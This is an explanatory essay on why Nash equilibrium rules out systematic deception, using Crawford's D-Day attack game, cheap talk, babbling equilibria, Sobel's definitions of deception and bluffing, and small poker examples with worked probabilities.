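# Why Nash equilibrium leaves little room for deception, and how game theorists model it

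## What are a Nash equilibrium and a deception, and how do they come into conflict?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as her own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which every player does the best she can against what the others actually do. In effect, every player predicts the others correctly. Deception conflicts with this because it works by making somebody predict wrongly. Armies, card players and salesmen regularly deceive one another, sometimes with messages that take almost no effort or money to send, yet under the standard analysis of conflict their victims seem to have no reason to be fooled.

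### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, players care about their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Matching Pennies is a simple example of a game. Two players, Row and Column, choose Heads or Tails at the same moment. Column wins if the choices match and Row wins if they differ; the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Because one player's gain always equals the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

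A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation and with every piece of private information she might have. Matching Pennies has only one situation, so a strategy can be as short as "Heads", which is a pure strategy because it leaves nothing to chance. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the pure strategies, such as 0.6 to Heads and 0.4 to Tails. The economist Vincent Crawford (2004) points out in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* that a choice need only be unpredictable to the opponent, so mixing does not require a coin. A general who decides in private with his staff may be playing a mixed strategy from the other side's point of view.

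A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what she believes the others do. If Column believes that Row plays Heads with probability 0.6, her best response is Heads, which earns her 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 on average, against −0.2 for Tails. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the strategies the others actually use. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four combinations one player would gain by switching. If both play Heads, for example, Row would rather play Tails, and if Row plays Tails, Column would rather play Tails too. The only equilibrium has both players choosing Heads half the time. Heads and Tails then both earn 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy, whereas the opponent could exploit any uneven mix.

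That definition assumes that each player is rational and also, as Crawford (2019) stresses in *Deceived while Rational?*, makes the far more demanding assumption that the players' beliefs about each other fit together. Suppose Column wrongly believes that Row always plays Tails, and so plays Tails herself. She is rational, since she responds as well as she can to what she believes, but equilibrium rules out her behavior because her belief is false. In his 2004 lecture, Crawford finds it reasonable to assume correct beliefs when players have long experience of similar games, but less plausible when the situation is new to them. An invasion of France is closer to the second case.

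### Private information and messages

In many games one player knows something that the others do not, which game theorists call private information. A poker hand is the usual example. In a small poker game, Ann and Bob play for a pot of two coins. Ann is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one, and only she has seen it. Bob's hand beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. Ann may bet one more coin, and Bob must then match it or give up the pot. If she does not bet, the player with the better hand wins the pot.

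Suppose Ann bets with every strong hand and with one in three of her weak ones. When she bets, Bob can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that her hand is strong. He multiplies the prior probability of each kind of hand by the probability that Ann bets with it, then divides the result for a strong hand by the total. A strong hand gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and a weak hand gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the probability that Ann is strong rises from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. To do this calculation, Bob needs to know Ann's strategy, including how often she bets with a weak hand.

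Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends Nash's idea to games like this one, with private information and moves in sequence. Each player's strategy must be a best response given her beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the players' actual strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It doesn't apply after a move that has zero probability under those strategies, because it would require dividing by zero. Ann's strategy belongs to such an equilibrium if Bob matches her bet two times in three, because neither player can then gain by changing strategy. Matching earns Bob 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0, the same as giving up. Betting a weak hand earns Ann 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as not betting it, and with a strong hand she does better by betting.

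Unlike Ann's bet, which puts a coin at risk, cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody and affect payoffs only through the response to them. "I am going to play Heads", spoken before a round of Matching Pennies, is cheap talk, but a figure in audited accounts is not, because a false one brings a penalty. The player who sends the message is the Sender, and the player who observes it and then acts is the Receiver. Cheap talk can be useful when the two want the same thing, but problems arise when their interests conflict. Two drivers on a narrow road, for example, both gain from "I'll keep left", and neither has a motive to say it falsely.

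### Lying and deceiving

Lying, unlike deceiving, doesn't require success, though people tend to use the two words interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reports that no definition of lying is universally accepted. On the most common one, a liar says something she believes is false, intending her listener to believe it. To deceive, on the traditional definition, is to intentionally cause a false belief. A girl who has homework but tells her friend she has none is lying whether or not the friend believes her, but she deceives the friend only if the friend believes her.

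Some lies deceive nobody. Sellers exaggerate the quality of their goods and referees overstate the talents of job candidates, but readers who know the custom discount these claims and end up with an accurate view. *Lying and Deception in Games*, by the economist Joel Sobel (2019), gives this practice, commonly called puffery, as its example of lying without deception. A lie can also fail to deceive by accident, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tries to protect a comrade by telling his interrogators that the man is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes him to be somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the captors learn the truth from the lie.

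People also deceive without lying. Kant imagined someone packing a bag as though for a journey, without saying anything, in order to catch a thief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the palter, a true statement that invites a false conclusion. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before.

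In a double bluff, the speaker tells the truth to somebody who expects a lie. Crawford takes a military example from Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao has read in the military texts that a commander makes a show of force where he is weak, so he takes the fires for a trick. He chooses the Huarong Road, and Kongming catches him.

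Sobel adapts the distinction to games. He calls a message a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the Sender knows to be true, whatever she intends and however the Receiver interprets it. He finds some support in an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight short stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief that it was false mattered most. Unlike lying, deception requires that the message change what the Receiver thinks.

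The philosophers' phrase "false belief" also needs loosening, because players in games mostly hold probabilities. A staff officer who gives Calais an 80 per cent chance of being the target believes nothing false, but if the attack is coming at Normandy, he is further from the truth than he would be at 40 per cent. Roughly in Sobel's sense, a Receiver is misled on an occasion when another available message would have left his belief closer to the truth. Someone whose beliefs are right on average can still be misled in this sense, as Bob is each time Ann bets a weak hand, even though his estimate of three chances in four is correct over many bets.

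A Receiver is systematically deceived when his inferences are wrong on average, given the Sender's true strategy, and the Sender profits from the error. This kind of deception conflicts with equilibrium because a Receiver who knows the true strategy and applies Bayes' rule to it makes no systematic error that anyone can exploit. He may still lose in a particular case.

### The attack game

Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, reduced the problem to a game with four outcomes, which he modelled on D-Day. The Sender, standing for the Allies, attacks either Calais (U) or Normandy (D). The Receiver, standing for the Germans, defends either Normandy (L) or Calais (R). The letters are short for up, down, left and right, after the rows and columns of the payoff table. An attack succeeds only where the defender is absent. Success at Normandy is worth 1 to the Sender and success at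 Calais is worth *a*, a number greater than 1, because a surprise attack would have been easier there. A failed attack is worth 0. The Receiver always gets the negative of the Sender's payoff. With *a* = 1.5 the table looks like this, with the Sender's payoff first in each cell:

| | L: defend Normandy | R: defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| **U: attack Calais** | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |
| **D: attack Normandy** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

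This game is close to Matching Pennies with unequal prizes, but an extra step at the start makes it a game about deception. The Sender first announces her plan with the message u (for Calais) or d (for Normandy). The message is cheap talk, and it reaches the Receiver without distortion. The two players then choose at the same time, so the Receiver has seen the announcement but not the attack. Both know all these rules, and each knows that the other knows them.

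The message gives both sides more strategies. The Receiver's strategy must now specify a defense for each of the two possible messages, so he has four pure strategies. He can always defend Normandy, always defend Calais, believe the message (defending Calais after u and Normandy after d), or invert it (defending Normandy after u and Calais after d). The Sender has eight pure strategies, because each must specify a message and an attack to follow each of the two messages, including the one she does not send.

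If the Receiver believes the message, the Sender can announce Calais, attack Normandy and win 1, or announce Normandy, attack Calais and win 1.5. If the Receiver assumes the opposite of the message, the Sender can win the same 1.5 by truthfully announcing Calais and attacking there. These wins depend on the Receiver's habit staying fixed while the Sender exploits it. In equilibrium, Crawford notes, the message carries no information and the Receiver ignores it.

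### Operation Fortitude and its two puzzles

Operation Fortitude was the Allied effort, in the first half of 1944, to mislead the German high command about the coming invasion. The Pas-de-Calais offered the shortest Channel crossing and the quickest route into Germany, and Rommel had fortified it heavily, so the planners reinforced the Germans' existing expectation of a landing there. They put General Patton, whom the Germans respected, in nominal command of a largely fictitious army group in south-east England. They simulated its radio traffic, stationed dummy landing craft along the coast, and had double agents report details such as uniform badges and vehicle markings, from which German intelligence could assemble the false picture for itself. When the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, the planners presented the landing as a diversion from a main attack still to come at Calais. Crawford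 reduces all of this to a single fake army in the Thames Estuary, treated as a message that has an obvious literal meaning and takes almost no resources to send, and concedes that the real history was "much more complex". The actual deception took months, many channels and some resources, and it aimed to hold German reserves back after the landing as well as to hide the landing place. His game has only one message and one battle, but it keeps the outcome that matters to him, in which the Germans put too much of their defence at Calais and the Allies won at Normandy.

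Crawford draws two puzzles from this. The first is why the Germans let the message sway them, when it came from an enemy who could easily fake it and who stood to gain exactly what they would lose. Assuming they were suspicious rather than trusting does not help much. Crawford remarks that they may have seen through the bluff, suspected a double bluff, and reversed the message once too often, but even then, a message that took an opponent little effort to send led them to move their defences to the wrong place.

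The second puzzle is why the Allies took the less valuable win. They finished in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, with a payoff of 1. If they expected the Germans to believe a feint, they could have feinted at Normandy, attacked an undefended Calais and won 1.5. Kongming's victory raises the same puzzle, since he too would have preferred, other things equal, to be on the main road.

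## Why can nobody be systematically deceived in a Nash equilibrium?

In the feint that Crawford's attack game represents, the Sender announces Calais (u) and attacks Normandy (D), while the Receiver believes the announcement and defends Calais (R). The Sender wins 1. But the Receiver's strategy is not a best response to the Sender's, because defending Normandy (L) after u would cut the Sender's payoff from 1 to 0. The successful feint is therefore not an equilibrium, since it requires the Receiver to be wrong about what u means.

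The Sender could also do better. Against a Receiver who believes every message, she could announce Normandy, attack Calais and win 1.5. But if she switched to this rule, a Receiver who knew it would defend Calais after d, so the deception would fail and she would again get 0.

Further corrections don't lead to a stable prediction. Suppose the Sender always announces Calais. The Receiver defends whichever of Calais and Normandy he expects her to attack, so she would rather attack the other. Crawford finds a similar flaw in investigators' assumption that no government would murder an opponent while its own officials were meeting him, because that belief makes such a meeting the ideal place for the murder.

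Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium only if neither player would change strategy on learning the other's. The Germans did not find out about the trick in time, but they would have acted differently had they known, so the pair of strategies fails this test. In equilibrium, a Receiver who knows what the Sender does with each message cannot be wrong, on average, about what the messages mean, so much of the conclusion already follows from the definition. It takes more work to find out how the two then behave, and why anyone should expect real players to pass the test.

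### The equilibrium of the attack game

Since no pair of fixed choices is stable, both players have to be unpredictable. Consider first the game without the message, and let *p* be the probability that the Sender attacks Calais. If the Receiver defends Normandy, he loses *a* whenever she attacks Calais, an average loss of *pa*. If he defends Calais, he loses 1 whenever she attacks Normandy, an average loss of 1 − *p*. If *pa* were larger, he would always defend Calais, and she would never want to attack there. If *pa* were smaller, he would always defend Normandy, and she would always want to attack Calais. Neither case can occur in equilibrium, so the two losses must be equal. Setting *pa* = 1 − *p* gives *p* = 1/(1 + *a*).

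The same reasoning determines how the Receiver defends. Let *q* be the probability that the Receiver defends Normandy. Attacking Calais earns the Sender *qa* on average, and attacking Normandy earns her 1 − *q*. She is willing to do either only if these payoffs are equal, so *q* is also 1/(1 + *a*), and her average payoff is *a*/(1 + *a*), which game theorists call the value of the game.

With *a* = 1.5, the Sender attacks Calais with probability 0.4, the Receiver defends Normandy with probability 0.4, and the value is 0.6. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

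| | Defend Normandy (0.4) | Defend Calais (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack Calais (0.4)** | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| **Attack Normandy (0.6)** | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The Sender attacks the better target less often because her probabilities have to keep the Receiver indifferent, and he has more to lose at Calais. If *a* rose to 4, she would attack Calais with probability 1/5, and he would defend it with probability 4/5.

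The historical result, a landing at Normandy against a defence concentrated on Calais, is in the bottom right-hand cell. It is the most likely of the four outcomes, at 36 per cent. Equilibrium can therefore explain why the Allies won, and why they won the less valuable prize. The fake army is harder to explain, because it has played no part in the calculation so far.

### Why a free message changes nothing

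Now the Sender speaks first. Her strategy can link the message to the attack in any way, so the chance *p* of an attack on Calais may now depend on the message. The Receiver knows *p* for each message because in equilibrium he knows her strategy. With *a* = 1.5, she will earn 1.5*p* on average if he defends Normandy and 1 − *p* if he defends Calais, and he chooses the defense that gives her less.

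At *p* = 0.4 both numbers are 0.6. Below 0.4 the first number is less than 0.6, and above 0.4 the second is. A message that shifts the odds in either direction therefore earns the Sender less than 0.6. Other messages can't make up the loss, because none can earn her more than 0.6 against a Receiver who responds as well as he can. But she can guarantee an average of 0.6 by attacking Calais with probability 0.4, whatever message she has sent. She then earns 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 if he defends Normandy and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if he defends Calais. A strategy with informative messages earns less than this, so it is not a best response and cannot be part of an equilibrium. The proof works for every *a*, with 1/(1 + *a*) in place of 0.4 and *a*/(1 + *a*) in place of 0.6.

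Suppose, for example, that the Sender says u half the time and d half the time. She attacks Calais after 20 per cent of the u messages and after 60 per cent of the d messages. Overall, she still attacks Calais 40 per cent of the time, as in the equilibrium without messages. But the Receiver can now base his defence on the message. After u he defends Normandy, which leaves her an expected payoff of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. After d he defends Calais, which leaves her 0.4. Her average payoff falls to 0.35 because her messages help him predict where she will attack.

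In equilibrium, the Receiver must defend Normandy 40 per cent of the time whatever message he gets. If he defended it more often after some message, the Sender could earn more than 0.6 by sending that message and attacking Calais, and if he defended it less often, she could do so by attacking Normandy. This applies even to messages she never sends in equilibrium. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what he should believe after such a message, but any other response would give her a reason to send it.

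The result is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the Receiver ignores them. The Sender may always announce Calais, always announce Normandy, or pick her words at random, as long as they are unrelated to where she attacks. Crawford extends the conclusion to any game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An informative message would let the Receiver choose a better response, and because his gain would be the Sender's loss, she would do better to make her message uninformative. The two drivers on the narrow road are in a different position because each gains when the other understands.

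If the Allies and the Germans had been playing this equilibrium, the Germans would have defended Calais with probability 0.6 with or without a dummy army in the Thames Estuary, and the Allies would have had no reason to put one there.

### Beliefs that average back to the prior

If a Receiver applies Bayes' rule to the Sender's true strategy, his beliefs will on average equal his prior, the probability he started with. Unlike the babbling result, this doesn't depend on opposed interests, and it also covers cases in which the Sender hides a fact, such as a poker hand, instead of a plan.

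Let P be the prior probability of some state of the world, such as Ann's having a strong hand, and let σ(*m*) be the probability that the Sender sends message *m* in that state. Sobel defines the Receiver's rational belief in that state after hearing *m* as σ(*m*)P divided by the total probability of hearing *m*. To average these beliefs over all messages, we multiply each one by the probability of hearing its message, which cancels the division and leaves σ(*m*)P, and then add up the results. The Sender always sends some message, so the σ(*m*) add up to 1 and the average belief equals the prior, P.

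In the poker game Ann bets with every strong hand and a third of her weak ones, so she bets two times in three. When she bets, Bob believes her hand is strong with probability 3/4. When she doesn't, he knows it is weak, so the probability is 0. His average belief is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2, which is what he believed before she acted.

If Bob were instead sure that Ann never bets a weak hand, she could take advantage of him by betting every hand. He would conclude each time that she is strong, so his average belief would be 1 when the truth is 1/2, and he would give up every pot. If he understood what she was doing, he would match every bet and earn an average of 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1 coin per hand. His mistaken belief leaves him systematically deceived, which can't happen in equilibrium because his beliefs there must follow from the way Ann actually plays.

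The result means that the Sender cannot push beliefs in the same direction every time. If a seller's praise raises a buyer's opinion of the goods, the absence of praise must lower it, and if she praises everything, her praise doesn't change the buyer's opinion. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the example of a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, the deception is "priced in", and if mates and predators give the signal equally reliably, seeing it is no evidence for one over the other.

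Because the Receiver knows the Sender's strategy, his beliefs are right for each message, not just on average. Among the occasions when he gives a state a probability of 0.8, that state is the true one in 80 per cent. A correct average alone would not protect him. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two equally common messages. The first message means that state A has probability 0.8, and the second that it has probability 0.2, but the Receiver has them the wrong way round. His beliefs still average to the correct 0.5, but they are badly wrong after every message.

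### The option of ignoring the message

A Receiver can always ignore the Sender's message, so in equilibrium he does at least as well, on average, as he would with his best fixed action against the Sender's actual strategy. For example, his available strategies include "defend Calais whatever she says" and "defend Normandy whatever she says". His equilibrium strategy is a best response to what the Sender actually does, so it must do at least as well as either of these.

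Outside equilibrium, a Receiver can fall far short of this guarantee. If the Sender always announces Normandy and attacks Calais, the trusting Receiver loses 1.5 every time, when he could have lost nothing by ignoring the messages and defending Calais. He can also do better than the guarantee when the messages are informative. Against the Sender who attacked Calais after 20 per cent of her u messages and 60 per cent of her d messages, either fixed defence loses 0.6 on average, but a Receiver who uses the messages loses only 0.35.

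The guarantee compares the Receiver's result only with what he could get against the Sender's actual strategy. He may still do worse than he would if she had no way of signalling. If the poker rules did not allow Ann to bet, Bob would win the two-coin pot half the time, for an average of 1 coin. When she can bet, he wins the pot only when she doesn't, which happens one time in three, and breaks even when she does, so he averages 2/3 of a coin. Ann's right to bet costs him a third of a coin per hand, even though he draws the correct inference from every bet.

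When interests are wholly opposed, the Receiver has a stronger safeguard that doesn't require him to understand the Sender. The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel point out in *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005) that a rational player in a zero-sum game can secure the value of the game whatever the opponent does. In the attack game, the Receiver defends Normandy with probability 0.4 and limits his average loss to 0.6, whether or not the Sender lies. He needs to know the payoffs to do this, but not what the announcement means. That makes it harder to explain why the Germans let the fake army influence them, since they could have protected themselves without knowing it was fake.

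### Knowing the rule without knowing the move

None of these results rules out a wrong belief on a single occasion. In the equilibrium of the attack game, the Sender wins at Calais in 16 per cent of plays and at Normandy in 36 per cent, so the defending army is in the wrong place 52 per cent of the time. A German commander who knew all the probabilities could still have been defending Calais on 6 June, when the Allies landed in Normandy.

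In equilibrium, the Receiver knows the Sender's strategy, but he may not know her move. In the feint at the start of this section, he could have predicted her move from her strategy, because she always attacked Normandy after announcing Calais. He can't do this reliably once she randomises or acts on information that only she has. Bob knows that Ann bets a third of her weak hands, but he doesn't know which hand she is holding. The Sender can therefore surprise the Receiver as often as her strategy allows, but she can't have a strategy he doesn't know about, such as bluffing far more often than he supposes.

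Ettinger and Jehiel define deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and take advantage of them. They observe that in the earlier literature on games with several stages, any player who draws inferences about an opponent's type understands the opponent's strategy perfectly, and such players "cannot be deceived". Whether this is true of every kind of deception depends on the definition, as Sobel notes, but it is true of systematic deception.

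Ettinger and Jehiel regard the absence of systematic deception as a weakness of the standard approach. They imagine a manipulative person deciding whether to look somebody in the eye, which honest people do naturally but takes him a little effort. In the standard equilibrium, he sometimes does it and sometimes doesn't, and the other person's response leaves him indifferent between the two. He therefore gains nothing from the trick, whereas people think of a successful manipulator as someone who does gain. Their own model, published in its final form as *A Theory of Deception* (2010), gives players only coarse knowledge of each other's strategies.

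### Where would correct beliefs come from?

Everything so far assumes that the Receiver knows the Sender's strategy, but the Receiver can be rational without knowing it. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), the game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger set out what would provide that knowledge. They begin by observing that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows the strategies the others have chosen, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is doing the best she can against the others' choices. When players randomise, they have to know one another's probabilities but not which actions they end up taking.

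Their main result for two players doesn't require a coin. Each player chooses one definite action, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it, which Aumann and Brandenburger call his conjecture. On this view, the Allies had decided on Normandy, and the 40 per cent for Calais would be the German staff's estimate of the chance of a landing there. The theorem is that the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each knows that the other is rational, and each knows the other's conjecture.

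To see the proof in the attack game, suppose that the announcement has convinced the Receiver that Calais is the target. The Sender knows this and knows that he is rational, so she expects him to defend Calais, and her best attack is Normandy. But the Receiver knows what she expects and that she is rational, so he can work out that she will attack Normandy, which contradicts the supposition. The same contradiction arises if he is convinced that the target is Normandy. He must therefore consider both attacks possible. Since he knows that she would only choose an attack that is best for her, both must be equally good in her eyes, which requires her to believe that he will defend Normandy with probability 0.4. By the same argument from her side, he must believe that she will attack Calais with probability 0.4.

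A deception like Fortitude has to violate at least one of the three conditions. It most likely violates the third, and probably for only one side. The Allied planners knew that the Germans expected a landing at Calais, but the Germans presumably did not know how heavily the Allies were counting on that expectation, or they would have had reason to doubt it.

Aumann and Brandenburger were surprised by how little common knowledge the theorem requires. Many game theorists, including the two of them in earlier work, had linked equilibrium to common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. With two players, the first of these levels is enough. With three or more, the players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and their beliefs may differ only because their information differs. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since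 players who know almost nothing may reach an equilibrium by accident. But each theorem fails if one drops any of its conditions or weakens it much. For instance, it isn't enough that both players are rational if one doubts that the other is.

It is still a strong assumption that a player knows what her opponent *thinks*. Aumann and Brandenburger address this with the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows them too, so she knows his conjecture about her. They add that they don't want to make too much of the example. It works because many customers have bargained before her, but nobody had statistics on how Allied commanders choose between Calais and Normandy.

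The other usual justification for correct beliefs is learning, which depends even more directly on precedents. A Receiver who has heard the same announcement a hundred times, and found the attack at Normandy in eighty of them, can estimate the odds from that record without knowing what the Sender thinks. As Receivers learn to defend Normandy after that announcement, the announcement stops being useful as a feint. Crawford jokes that with enough repetition under stable conditions "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium". His human example is professional tennis at Wimbledon, which Mark Walker and John Wooders studied in 2001. The server and returner face a problem much like the attack game, but they face it point after point and can watch each other's habits.

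Crawford argues that in a situation without precedent, players have to reach equilibrium by thinking instead of learning. The Germans had seen Allied landings in North Africa and Italy, but they had no record from which to work out how often a fake army at Calais meant an attack at Normandy. To arrive at 0.4, the Receiver has to find the probability that would leave the Sender indifferent, while assuming that she is doing the same calculation about him. Crawford remarks that even people who work with numbers for a living find such reasoning unnatural, and he expects players to use something simpler, such as thinking only a few steps ahead.

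## In what sense can a player still be misled in equilibrium?

Bob works out correctly that three in four of Ann's bets come from strong hands, yet he still folds to some weak ones. Whether Ann deceives him when he does depends on the definition of deception. Sobel agrees that equilibrium excludes deception if deceiving means inducing non-rational beliefs, which are beliefs that do not follow by Bayes' rule from the Sender's true strategy. But he prefers a broader definition, under which a Sender can deceive a Receiver who reasons perfectly. Sobel published the final version of his paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020.

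### Further from the truth

In Sobel's model the Sender knows the state of the world, such as the hand she holds or the landing place her side has already chosen. The Receiver forms a belief about the state from her message. A message *m* is deceptive in a given state if there is another message *n* that meets two conditions. After *n* the Receiver would give the true state some positive probability, and his belief after *m* is a mixture of his belief after *n* and a belief that rules the truth out. If θ is the true state and μ(· | *m*) is the belief after *m*, the second condition is

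μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ, where 0 ≤ *p* < 1 and ρ(θ) = 0.

Suppose an attack is coming at Normandy, and the Receiver also considers Calais and Norway possible. After *n* he would give the three places, in that order, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After *m* he gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second belief is half of the first (0.3, 0.1 and 0.1) plus half of a certainty in Calais (0, 0.5 and 0), so *m* is deceptive with *p* = 1/2. Sobel proves that *m* is deceptive exactly when the odds on the truth against each other possibility are no higher after *m* than after *n*, and lower in at least one case. Here the odds on Normandy against Calais fall from 3:1 to 1:2, while the odds on Normandy against Norway stay at 3:1.

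Sobel considered two simpler definitions of deception. The first requires the Receiver to assign zero probability to the truth. This is too narrow, because only a very naive Receiver, or one with a wrong model of the situation, does so. The second counts the Receiver as deceived whenever they are less than certain of the truth, which is too broad because the Receiver is almost never certain in an interesting game.

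He also defines a stricter notion, in which a message is strongly deceptive if some other message would have moved the Receiver straight towards the truth, raising its probability and shrinking those of all the false possibilities in the same proportion. To make *m* strongly deceptive in the example, the Sender would need a message that led to a belief such as 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05. The two notions coincide when there are only two states, but with more states strong deception is unusual because three beliefs seldom lie on one line.

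The difference affects whether deception hurts the Receiver. A message is damaging in a given state if another message would have led him to an action that is better for him in that state. A strongly deceptive message that changes what the Receiver does always damages him, whatever his preferences. A message that is deceptive but not strongly so can help him by accident. Suppose a commander must decide only whether to keep a division in Norway, which is worth doing if the risk there exceeds 15 per cent. He would keep it there after *n*, but he withdraws it after the deceptive message *m*. The attack is coming at Normandy, so the division would have been wasted in Norway and *m* helps him. Sobel shows that such accidents cannot happen if the Receiver has one right action for each state and every other action earns him nothing.

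### Equilibria without deception

In a babbling equilibrium, the Receiver holds the same belief after every message, so no other message would have brought him closer to the truth. His belief may be badly wrong in a particular case, but the Sender's message did not cause the error.

Deception is also absent from a separating equilibrium, which the encyclopedia entry *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one where different types of Sender use non-overlapping sets of signals. The Receiver can then infer the truth from the signal, even if the Sender isn't honest. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani studied Senders whose utility falls the further a lie departs from the truth. In their separating equilibrium, Senders exaggerate and the Receiver correctly discounts the exaggeration, as with puffery.

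Deception in equilibrium therefore requires messages that change beliefs without removing all doubt. Sobel takes an example from the economist Kristóf Madarász, which can represent a company reporting its results to an investor who may pay for an audit. The company gains from reporting good results but pays a larger penalty if an audit exposes a false report. In equilibrium, it reports good results truthfully and sometimes reports bad results as good. The investor audits favourable reports only when an audit is cheap enough. When he doesn't audit, his estimate falls between what he believed before the report and what he would believe if he knew the results were good. This estimate is right on average but too high whenever the report is false. A false report is then not only a lie but also deceptive and damaging, since an honest report would have told him the truth.

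It is also a bluff in Sobel's technical sense. He defines a charade as anything the Sender would not do if the Receiver already knew the state, and a bluff as a charade that deceives. A student who takes a useless degree only to prove her ability to employers is engaged in a charade, since she wouldn't take it if they could see her ability directly. If only able students take the degree, employers learn the truth from it, so she is not bluffing. Deception can also occur without a charade. In a cheap-talk game, where messages don't directly affect payoffs, a Sender with no further move would be indifferent about what to say to a Receiver who already knew the state, so none of her messages is a charade, even one that deceives.

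### The arithmetic of a bluff

Poker is Sobel's standard example of bluffing, and a small version of it is enough to derive how often a player should bluff. Ann and Bob now play their earlier game for a pot of one coin instead of two. Ann is again equally likely to hold the best hand or the worst, and Bob can answer her one-coin bet by matching it (calling) or giving up the pot (folding).

Let *r* be the probability that a bet is a bluff. If Bob calls a bluff, he wins two coins, the pot and Ann's bet. If he calls when Ann has the best hand, he loses one. Calling earns him 2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1 on average, and folding earns him 0. If *r* were above 1/3, Bob would call every bet, and Ann would stop bluffing. If it were below 1/3, he would fold every time, and she would bluff whenever she had the worst hand. So in equilibrium *r* must be 1/3. Ann always bets the best hand, so if she bets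 the worst hand with probability *b*, then *r* = *b*/(1 + *b*), which equals 1/3 when *b* = 1/2.

For Ann to bluff only some of the time, Bob must call just often enough to make her indifferent between betting a bad hand and not betting it. If he calls with probability *c*, a bluff wins her the one-coin pot with probability 1 − *c* and loses her a coin with probability *c*, so she earns 1 − 2*c* coins on average. She earns 0 if she doesn't bet a bad hand, so *c* must be 1/2. With the best hand, she then earns an average of 1.5 coins by betting and only 1 by not betting, so she always bets it.

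For a pot of P and a bet of B, the same steps give a bluffing frequency of B/(P + B) and a calling frequency of P/(P + B). In the earlier game, with its two-coin pot, these were 1/3 and 2/3. Ann can bluff more when the bet is large relative to the pot, because Bob then risks more for each coin he might win.

Ann bets three-quarters of her hands, and two-thirds of those bets come from the best hand. A bet is therefore evidence of strength, and Bob is right to raise his estimate that she has the best hand from 1/2 to 2/3. When she is bluffing, however, he gives the truth a probability of only 1/3, whereas he would have been certain of it if she had not bet. His belief after a bet puts a weight of 1/3 on certainty that her hand is bad and 2/3 on certainty that it is good, which fits Sobel's definition with *p* = 1/3. Ann would not have bet the bad hand if Bob could see her cards, so the bet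 is a bluff in Sobel's sense as well as the ordinary one.

Bob's average winnings against Ann's equilibrium strategy, in coins, are these:

| Bob's strategy | Best hand, bet (1/2 of deals) | Worst hand, bet (1/4) | Worst hand, no bet (1/4) | All deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Always fold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Call half the time | −1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Bob does no worse by calling half the time than by always calling or always folding, and Ann could take advantage of either habit. If he always folded, she could win every pot by betting every hand. If he always called, she could bet only her best hands, and he would break even. If he calls half the time, he averages a quarter of a coin however often she bluffs.

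Sobel finds no bluffs in pure-strategy equilibria of two-player zero-sum games. But when a Sender with private information randomises in equilibrium in such a game, she is bluffing except in unusual cases.

### Does the bluffer gain anything?

For Ettinger and Jehiel, a player who draws the right inferences and an opponent who gains nothing from the trick do not amount to deception. They made the point about a manipulator who sometimes looks people in the eye, and the poker numbers bear them out. Ann earns 0 from a bad hand whether she bets it or not. Bob loses nothing by her bluff either, on average. The table has him winning 1 coin when she bets a bad hand and 1 coin when she doesn't, because the extra coin he takes when he calls makes up for the pot he loses when he folds. (Sobel's result that strong deception does damage doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the message itself leaves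 the Receiver's payoff alone, and a bet raises the stakes.)

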